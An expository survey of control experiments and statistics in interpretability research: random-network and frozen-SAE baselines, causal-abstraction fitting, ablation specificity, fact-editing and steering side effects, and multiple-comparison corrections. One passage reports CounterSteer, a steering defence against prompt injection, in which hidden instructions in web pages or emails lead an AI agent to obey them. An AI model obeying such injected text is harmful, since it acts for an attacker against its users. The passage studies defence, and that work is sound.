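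Some earlier comparisons also favoured SAEs. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2023 study of one-layer transformers found that description scores separated trained networks from random ones well, and a 2024 study of networks trained on chess found much more meaningful structure in the trained networks than in random ones. In their own results, random versions of small models also scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that random networks do better on language than on chess because many language concepts appear rarely and correspond to particular words. A chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to a particular word and may not be rare.

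### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which assigns each feature a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- The decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, and only the encoder learned.
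- The decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (a "soft-frozen" decoder).
- The encoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learned.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. The restricted SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on three common measures. The score for describing features was 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. For sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature identifies a concept such as a text's language or topic, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

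These figures make the controls look more random than they were. The closest matches on description and causal editing came from soft-frozen decoders, which could still learn a good deal. If r is a feature's random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, the feature can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

A decoder vector in a soft-frozen SAE can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction u. In Gemma-2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with u. Korznikov and colleagues chose this restriction because they noticed that an ordinary SAE's error levels off while its decoder is still close to its random start. Good scores for soft-frozen SAEs suggest that small adjustments are enough to do well on current measures, not that random features do equally well.

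Fully frozen parts are the stricter control, and they performed clearly worse on two measures.

| | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The two rows come from different SAE designs, and the range covers several levels of sparsity.)

The causal editing scores also need a baseline. The researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", after which the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder achieved between a third and a half of the ordinary SAE's improvement, and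 the frozen encoder a little over half.

The results from SAEs with frozen parts cast the most doubt on the usual interpretation of sparse probing. With 225 features active at a time, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE, and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65, while guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, and the test selects the best match. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

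The evidence on descriptions is more mixed. Only about 30 per cent of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7, though some had convincing descriptions. A few well-chosen examples would have hidden the difference between these features and those of an ordinary SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures and not as a verdict against SAEs. They suggest that a new SAE design should have to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin.

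### Random directions as a control for neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the individual neurons of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without using SAEs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the study that November as a companion to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

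Heap and colleagues obtained good description scores even from random transformers, so the 95 per cent alone would not show that the descriptions capture learned computations. Tigges and colleagues also had a model simulate each neuron's strong activations from its description. Putting these simulated values into the network reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

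A random network couldn't serve as the control for this second test because its predictions are already so poor that ablation can't make them meaningfully worse. Heap and colleagues found the same limitation in a common SAE measure, the share of the model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. They consider it meaningful only for a trained model.

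A random direction avoids this problem because it leaves the network intact. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. They report that most neurons have either one function or one that matters far more than the others. A random direction in a layer's neuron space combines many neurons. If the same analysis found equally few functions for random directions, neurons would have no special status as units, even if the descriptions of them worked well.

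A mixture of hundreds of neurons is a relatively easy control to beat when the claim is that neurons are the best units to study. Such a mixture is likely to have many functions, so almost any sensible choice of units would look simpler. Directions learned by another method, such as SAE features, are a harder comparison.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interchange interventions test what happens when an activation changes, so they may seem less vulnerable. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind them, a network implements an algorithm if the two give the same output after every interchange intervention. To find one of the algorithm's variables in the network, the experimenter needs an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses an activation so that the variable has its own coordinates. The experimenter applies φ to the activations from two runs, copies those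 coordinates from one to the other, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹.

Distributed alignment search restricts φ to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can be fitted perfectly to any network that solves the task by choosing a suitable invertible φ. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.

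The result is less surprising given that an unrestricted map φ can do the algorithm's computation itself. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and store it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

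The proof assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments went beyond that case. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task, in which "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping in the opposite value should change the answer to "Kristi".

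The non-linear maps were small invertible neural networks trained on a million such swaps. Pythia models with random weights and 31 to 410 million parameters could not do the task at all, yet the maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in them. Guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent.

Partly trained checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model gave a similar result. The largest non-linear map fitted almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even those from before the model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps, however, rose roughly in line with the model's performance. An experimenter who used only the non-linear map and the fully trained model would have had no reason to doubt the perfect score.

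### Restricting the map and changing the names

In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the test sentences used entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, the non-linear map still fitted perfectly and the linear map fitted fairly well. The maps for the random network had apparently depended on the particular names in their training data.

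A developer of distributed alignment search makes a similar argument in the annotations to *Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 song that mocks both SAEs and causal methods. The developers compared trained networks with random ones from the start, and the structure they found in random networks did not generalise in any meaningful way. The developer therefore recommends testing on new cases, which is impossible if the training data already include every relevant example.

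But according to the annotations, the proof about non-linear maps still "seems to cut very deep", because a perfect map exists for new inputs too. The proof does not show that a researcher could find that map from limited data, and the experiment with new names suggests that finding it is difficult. A larger map with more training names might still succeed. The safest comparison therefore applies the same kind of map to trained and random networks and tests both on new names. The difference in accuracy works like Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which Arora and colleagues had already adapted to causal interventions in 2024.

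Restricting φ to linear functions rules out maps that can compute anything, and this restriction makes sense if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a map without such a reason.

Even linear maps can produce false results in trained networks. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an algorithm that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. It used prompts such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Testing a false hypothesis on a trained network is another way to build a negative control.

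Suppose an activation has one coordinate g for the subject's gender and another coordinate n that makes later layers favour a singular or plural verb. A linear map can define two new coordinates:

z₁ = n + kg and z₂ = g

Copying z₁ from a source run into a base run, with z₂ unchanged, sets the verb coordinate to

new n = n_source + k(g_source − g_base)

Suppose g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", n is −2 in both sentences, and k is 3. The new value is then −2 + 3 × 2 = 4. The model now favours "are" after "The man next to the counter", although it normally never uses gender to choose a verb. The experimenter can make k as large as necessary. A rotation cannot amplify the difference in this way, but it can still link the two coordinates, as in Makelov and colleagues' example of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

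In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates found such a link, with stronger effects than a rotation alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map also seemed to find the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that every method in the MIB benchmark had struggled to locate. This case is more worrying because the model could plausibly be using a carry to add.

Two checks counted against the carry result. In the first, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane given by the map and recorded the model's answers. For a genuine variable, such as the number of a sentence's subject, the natural singular and plural activations lay in the areas that produced singular and plural verbs. For the supposed carry, the natural activations with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other, and nothing in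 the model's ordinary behaviour connected the two diagonals.

The second check was to ablate the plane. Accuracy on addition was 98.8 per cent afterwards, compared with 99.1 per cent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 per cent after ablating random planes. The model hardly needed the plane. However, accuracy without it was about 2.5 standard deviations below the average for random planes, so the plane may have contributed slightly. Sutter and colleagues note that other components can compensate for an ablation, so they treat the small drop as strong evidence, not proof.

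## Measuring behaviour that should not change

Controls that use random directions or random networks replace the real edit or the trained network. A researcher can also keep both and measure a second behaviour that the claimed mechanism should not affect. If removing a circuit for naming cities also ruins the model's arithmetic, the circuit does more than name cities.

### Two circuits and two tasks

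Suppose a researcher has found one circuit for naming a landmark's city and another for adding two-digit numbers. The researcher ablates each circuit in turn and tests the network on both tasks. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for three invented networks.

| Network | Ablated circuit | Fall on cities | Fall on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own circuit | Cities | 60 | 2 |
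| | Addition | 3 | 55 |
| Both circuits contain a part that every task needs | Cities | 60 | 56 |
| | Addition | 58 | 55 |
| The city task is easy to disrupt | Cities | 60 | 5 |
| | Addition | 50 | 8 |

Ablating the city circuit lowers the score on the city task by 60 points in all three networks, so we can't tell them apart by that drop alone. Comparing it with the effect of ablating random components might not help either, because a random selection could easily miss the part that every task needs.

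Measuring addition after the same ablation rules out the second network but not the third, where addition survives only because it is robust. Ablating the addition circuit as well distinguishes the first network from the third, because in the first network each ablation harms its own task far more than the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. In the classic example, Paul Broca's patients understood language but could no longer speak, while Carl Wernicke's patients produced fluent but jumbled speech and could not understand language. A difference in robustness between the two tasks cannot explain this pattern, because the more robust task would then do better after both ablations. The two circuits may still share some parts, as long as each also has a part that the other task does not need.

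Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turn this comparison into a number. If Δ_A(B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit, then

specificity gap for A = Δ_A(A) − average of Δ_A(B) over the other tasks B

For the city task, the gap is 57 points in the first network, 2 in the second and 10 in the third. Because the formula compares falls on a single task, that task's general fragility largely cancels. (The score S_f in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* instead keeps the ablated feature fixed and compares two sets of tokens.)

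### Circuits that pass one control and fail the other

Li and Subramani applied this test to five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10 per cent of parts with the highest attribution scores. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They computed the scores both by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and by relevance patching, which propagates credit backwards through the network using modified rules.

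Ablating a task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks, found with integrated gradients, lowered accuracy on that task more than ablating the same number of random components of the same types. The difference averaged 56 per cent of the model's normal accuracy. But ablating other tasks' circuits lowered accuracy on that task almost as much.

| Parts of the circuit | Scoring method | Specificity gap, ablating with zeros | Specificity gap, ablating with averages |
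|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The gap may be near zero partly because the ablations were so large. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit containing 10 per cent of these components has about 23. In the Gemma models, the circuits found with integrated gradients consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Ablating one therefore probably removed most of the model's MLP blocks, leaving it able to do hardly any task. Smaller ablations would be more likely to reveal any task-specific part of a circuit.

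Li and Subramani separated the components that two circuits shared from those found in only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

The neuron circuits were more specific but less complete. Typically only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the circuit for the whole task. SAE features gave similar results in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tried them.

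*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something close to a double dissociation between neurons for language and neurons for physical reasoning. In six models, ablating neurons selected on one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. Ablating neurons for physical reasoning reduced accuracy on physical-reasoning tasks by 16.0 per cent. The models made grammatical errors but largely kept their reasoning after the language ablations, and reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences after the physical-reasoning ablations.

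Two ablations can also produce different symptoms without involving separate parts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like a patient with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The two sets of heads usually overlapped more than expected by chance. In one test of Pythia-6.9B, the single head whose removal produced Wernicke-like answers was among the 578 heads whose joint removal produced Broca-like ones. A double dissociation therefore requires each ablation to spare what the other damages, as well as to produce different symptoms.

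Comparing the components of two circuits cannot replace measuring their behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for formal tasks, such as grammar, with circuits for functional tasks, which use language for some purpose. Circuits for different formal tasks did not overlap especially strongly. But when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks.

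### Choosing the task that should survive

Almost any well-targeted ablation will leave performance intact on a task that has nothing in common with the target task, but it should impair performance on a task that shares a step with the target. The researcher therefore needs to know which steps the tasks share.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that look unrelated: indirect object identification, and answering a question such as "What color is the pencil?" after a list of coloured objects. The circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer from the text. The main difference is in the heads between these two steps. On the first task, three "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads' attention away from the wrong name,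 while on the second, three "content gatherer" heads steer it towards the object in the question.

A researcher who ablated the copying heads and used the colour task as a negative control would see the model fail at both tasks, and might wrongly conclude that the heads have no particular function. At least in GPT-2 Small, the circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater has essentially no overlap with the indirect-object circuit, so the model could probably still do that task after the ablation. But the same would be true if the heads copied any word from any list, so this result could not show that they specialise in indirect objects.

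The colour task is a better control for the heads that differ between the two tasks. Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, which lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to guessing among three colours. When they did the same to three random heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9 per cent. Patching the signal from the inhibition heads, which the indirect-object task relies on, slightly improved performance on the colour task. A double dissociation would also require blocking the content gatherers on the indirect-object task and finding little change.

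When one task contains another, ablating the components for the simpler task should harm both, so a double dissociation is the wrong prediction. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict steps in proofs. A simple task was to prove "p and q", and a composite one was to prove "(p and q) or r", which requires the same step plus a choice of the left side. When they ablated the components that appeared in the composite task's circuit but not in the simple tasks' circuits, accuracy fell on composite proofs but was largely preserved on the corresponding simple ones. Composite proofs may also be easier to disrupt, so this design still needs a baseline in which random components are ablated.

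Performance on the control task must also have room to fall, and the test needs enough statistical power to detect a drop. If a model is about 80 per cent accurate and answers 200 questions before the edit and a different 200 afterwards, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 percentage points. Using the same questions both times usually lowers this minimum.

### RAVEL and the attributes of a city

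When an experiment edits one variable inside an activation, the natural control is another fact about the same thing. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. As in the causal editing test of SAEs, a patch from Tokyo into Paris should change the targeted fact, such as the continent, but not others, such as the language.

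For an attribute A, Huang and colleagues calculate two rates and average them:

- Cause(A) is the share of prompts about A on which the patch produces the other entity's answer.
- Iso(A) is the share of prompts on which the original answer survives, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Iso(A))/2.

The benchmark includes only prompts that the model answers correctly without an edit, so an edit that did nothing would again score about 50 per cent. The best scores for Llama-2 7B were not far above that.

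| What the patch replaced | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Selected SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| A subspace from distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary distributed alignment search is trained only to change the target attribute, and its "continent" feature also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Training it to leave other attributes unchanged reduced these side effects, but also made the negative control part of the training objective. A good Iso score on those attributes then shows that a subspace that leaves them unchanged exists. Testing whether that subspace leaves anything else unchanged requires an attribute that was not used in training.

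None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues treat this as a possible insight into how the model stores knowledge. When one attribute depends on another, a faithful edit may change both. If the model works out a city's continent from its country, an edit that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, yet Iso counts that as a failure because it measures isolation.

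### Edited facts and their neighbours

Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights face the same problem. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which changes one MLP layer to store a new fact, and CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing such edits. After an edit that makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, the benchmark checks whether the model still places other Paris landmarks in Paris. The overall score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited fact, success on paraphrases and accuracy on neighbouring facts like these (specificity). A method with rates of 1, 1 and 0.1 scores 0.25, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.7, so successful edits cannot make up for very poor specificity.

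Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that the neighbour test was too easy. They put the edited fact in front of each test prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". The table gives the share of prompts on which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, still gave the true answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one.

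| Edit | Original prompts | With the edited fact in front | Loss relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04, then 0.09 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.04, then 0.30 |
| MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.01, then 0.23 |

The unedited model also did worse on the harder prompts, perhaps because the added sentence had just mentioned the wrong answer. Its score fell by 0.20 between the two tests. Without that baseline, the researchers would have attributed the full loss of 0.46 to ROME. MEMIT had looked the most specific on the easier test, but fine-tuning ranked first on the harder prompts. However, fine-tuning was less successful on paraphrases of the edited fact, so its smaller side effects may partly reflect a weaker edit.

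A comparison of two answers also misses changes to every other word. In one example, an edit placing the Louvre in Rome made the model favour "Vatican" too. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore measured the whole distribution of next words with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/P*(w))

where P(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and P*(w) the probability after it. Putting the edited fact in front raised this divergence about fivefold for ROME in GPT-J and 1.6-fold for fine-tuning.

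### Side effects of steering

Stronger edits tend to have more side effects, so a fair comparison of methods varies the strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* for 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, most of them forms of activation steering. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and tried to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

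Eleven other measures covered fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues divided each loss by the measure's range and averaged the results:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (loss on measure j / range of measure j)

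Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. The baseline was a written instruction to mention the concept, and no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than this baseline without a larger composite side effect. The composite weighted its measures equally, but the result hardly depended on this choice. Under a million random weightings, the result held in more than 99.8 per cent of cases for each model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it held in 89 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger one.

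These are results for the smaller model on 50 concepts and English prompts, with both losses also on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Learned steering at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between two average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The same, with random labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

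An answer about cooking that has to mention volcanoes will be less relevant however the model produces it. The written instruction gives a rough idea of that unavoidable loss. The simple difference vector had a much smaller intended effect and a larger loss on both measures, so much of its damage probably came from something else. The random-label control suggests that not every edit does such damage. But the difference between two randomly chosen groups is usually a short vector, so the control edit may have been smaller than the real one.

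The composite can understate unintended effects because gains on one measure cancel losses on another. Some weak steering vectors improved the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Such gains are also unintended effects, so a test of specificity should average the absolute values of the changes.

Side effects also depended on the language of the prompts. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the smaller model usually expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but its responses lost more relevance under 11 of 13 methods and more fluency under 9.

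### Components with more than one function

One objection to all these tests is that unrelated tasks may share components. They will if a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A network may also learn a useful operation once and apply it everywhere. Li and Subramani acknowledge this and suggest that reuse might even help models generalise. On this view, harm to a second task does not refute the claim that a component takes part in the first.

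The objection holds for claims that a component takes part in a task, but not for claims that it serves only that task. Any number of side effects are compatible with "the model needs this head to identify indirect objects", but not with "this is the indirect-object head". A shared component is also ambiguous evidence, because it may perform the same step in both tasks or be one that almost every computation requires.

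A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by predicting the side effect. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active on the colour task but sent a confused signal. If the heads' function was to suppress wrong candidates in general, making them suppress the wrong colours should improve accuracy. Adjusting four heads to do this raised accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the copying heads responded as they do on the indirect-object task. This change on another task supported the proposed mechanism because the researchers had predicted it.

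The wording of the claim should follow the pattern of results:

| What happens after the ablation | How to word the claim |
|---|---|
| The target suffers, and similar tasks do not | The model uses this part for the target, and any effect on the other tasks tested is smaller than a stated size |
| The target suffers, along with the tasks that share one particular step | The model uses this part for that step, in the tasks tested |
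| Every task suffers about equally | The target depends on this part, but there is no evidence that the part is specific to it |

In the last case, a smaller edit may still support a narrower claim. An MLP block that every task needs can contain a direction that only one task uses, and ablating the whole block cannot reveal that direction.

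## How many controls to run and what to fix in advance

A single control is only one random draw, so researchers run many and calculate how unusual the real effect is compared with the control results. This calculation is misleading if they searched many sites and reported the best one, or stopped collecting data when the result looked good.

### A p-value from repeated controls

If the experimenter runs B controls, the Monte Carlo p-value is

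p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

The real edit counts as one of the draws, which is why 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator. If the real edit were no different from the controls, each of the B + 1 results would be equally likely to be the largest, so the real edit would have the largest result with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give, however large the effect.

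| Controls (B) | Smallest possible p | p if one control does as well as the real edit | Controls that can do as well with p still at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.286 | p cannot reach 0.05 |
| 20 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/101 = 0.0099 | 0.020 | 4 |

With 20 controls, one lucky control is enough to spoil the result. Suppose the real effect is larger than 98 per cent of the effects that controls of this kind produce. It would reach p ≤ 0.05 about 67 per cent of the time with 20 controls and 95 per cent of the time with 100. Extra prompts do not solve this problem. They measure the effect of each edit more precisely, but six random directions are still only six draws. (The probe experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 randomised networks, so their p-values could not fall below 0.0099.)

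Russinovich (2026) ran into this limit in *CounterSteer* when testing a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. The defence subtracts a fitted direction from the activations at every token of the retrieved text. On 141 attack cases, 2.6 per cent of attacks succeeded when the defence used the fitted direction, and 19.1 per cent when it used a matched random one. The fitted direction's rate was 4.7 standard deviations below the results for six random directions, but the p-value was 0.125.

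The reported p-value of 0.125 (1/8) requires seven random directions, while six would give 0.143 (1/7). Russinovich calls the comparison a "six-draw null" but says the test covers "seven draws". Either the test included one more random direction, or the seven draws include the fitted direction and the p-value should be 0.143. In both cases, the result is not significant at 0.05, as Russinovich acknowledges.

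An effect of 4.7 standard deviations can still be inconclusive when it is measured against only six random directions. If the random directions' results followed a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, the probability of a result this extreme would be about one in a million. Estimating the mean and spread from six draws raises it to about 0.004. Even this figure assumes a normal distribution, which six draws cannot confirm. A normal distribution also allows negative values, but attack success rates cannot fall below zero. On the data used for fitting, success rates with random directions ranged from 0 to 47.7 per cent. The Monte Carlo p-value makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs more draws.

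Russinovich had other evidence that the direction matters. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised the success rate of attacks on the same model, gpt-oss-20b, by 11 to 22 percentage points, while the random control directions never raised it. The p-value of 0.125 is therefore a reason to run more controls rather than to reject the direction.

### Scanning every layer and head

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Suppose a researcher fits a city direction in each of the 144 heads, ablates it, and tests the effect at a significance threshold of 0.05. If no head carries information about the city, about seven heads will still pass the test on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^144, or 99.9 per cent.

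*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the model and correlated the principal components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they did not expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

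The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/144 = 0.00035. Reaching that threshold with a Monte Carlo p-value takes at least 2,879 controls for every head. A researcher can use much less computation by repeating the whole scan with shuffled city labels and keeping only the largest effect from each repeat. The researcher then compares the largest real effect with these maxima, using the same formula for p. One hundred shuffled scans are enough to reach p = 0.0099 for the search as a whole. The effects must be on a comparable scale, for example in standard errors, or most of the maxima will come from the noisiest heads.

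A researcher who can tolerate some false positives can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. The researcher sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no greater than 0.05k/K, and accepts the first k results. If the tests are independent, false positives make up at most 5 per cent of the accepted results on average.

### Choosing a site and then measuring it

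Correcting the p-value does not correct the estimated size of the effect. Suppose again that none of the 144 heads affects the Rome–Paris gap, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 units. The largest estimate will average about 0.53 units by chance. Reporting that head's effect from the same data is circular, because the researcher chose the head for its large estimate. On new prompts, its estimate would average zero. A head with a real effect would also tend to look stronger than it is, because a head is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, similar analyses in brain imaging produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

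The remedy is to divide the data into three parts before starting. The researcher can use the development data freely to try out prompts, measures and edit strengths. Once the procedure is settled, the researcher uses it to choose a site on the selection data, then measures that site's effect once on the test data. Changing the site after looking at the test data would bias the final measurement. Using the same data for development and selection might lead to a poor choice of site, though it would not bias that measurement. In Eftekharizadeh's study of misleading cues, the selected components' advantage over random ones shrank on questions separate from those used to select them.

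Selection can also favour the wrong method. For gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich tried at least 16 directions, 16 strengths and 20 combinations or variants on development data. One variant let through 6.3 per cent of one type of web-page attack, compared with 12.6 per cent for the version eventually adopted (p = 0.031). In a single run on test data, these attacks succeeded in four of 24 cases with the variant (16.7 per cent) and one of 24 with the adopted version (4.2 per cent). The variant also did worse on two other sets of attacks. The web-page test is too small to show that the variant is worse, but its advantage did not carry over to new data.

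The test data must differ from the rest of the data in the ways the claim is meant to cover. If ten prompts share a template, putting five in each part tests little more than new names in the same sentences. Russinovich separated the individual cases and most of the attack templates, but later found that 12 of 52 web-page test cases differed from a development template only in letter case or a single space. Russinovich kept them in the main result, because removing them would have changed the test after its results were known, and also reported the other 40 separately.

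Before opening the test data, researchers should therefore write down:

- the output measure and the rule for choosing the site
- the type and number of controls
- the threshold for success
- the grounds for excluding a case
- when data collection will stop

A record of the choices fixed in advance is more convincing if someone else holds a dated copy. Russinovich published files specifying the comparisons, data splits, strengths and hypotheses, but the only evidence that these files existed before the tests is the study's own logs.

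### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On each example, Shi and colleagues subtracted the model's score from the circuit's. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half the examples. They allowed a margin of 10 percentage points, so the two counted as equivalent if the true rate at which the circuit outscored the model was between 40 and 60 per cent.

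Shi and colleagues used the independence test to check whether the circuit is responsible for all of the behaviour. They removed the circuit and tested whether the remaining model's scores were still statistically related to the full model's scores. Any relation means that some information about the task remains outside the circuit.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues removed each edge and recorded the change in the circuit's score. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed did nothing useful, and removed edges from those. They counted an edge as unnecessary if removing it had no more effect than removing most of the random ones. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

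They tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Network | Preserves the behaviour | Carries all of it | Has no spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence; calculating the share of "x" tokens | Compiled | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Small transformer | Fails | Passes | Passes |
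| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Small transformer | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 Small | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Choosing a later year ("from the year 1973 to the year 19…") | GPT-2 Small | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A circuit passes each of these tests when the data fail to show a fault, so a test with low power would pass bad circuits. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a fault, so the failures are more informative than the passes. But a circuit can fail the equivalence test even if its scores are close to the model's. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that always scored very slightly lower would fail.

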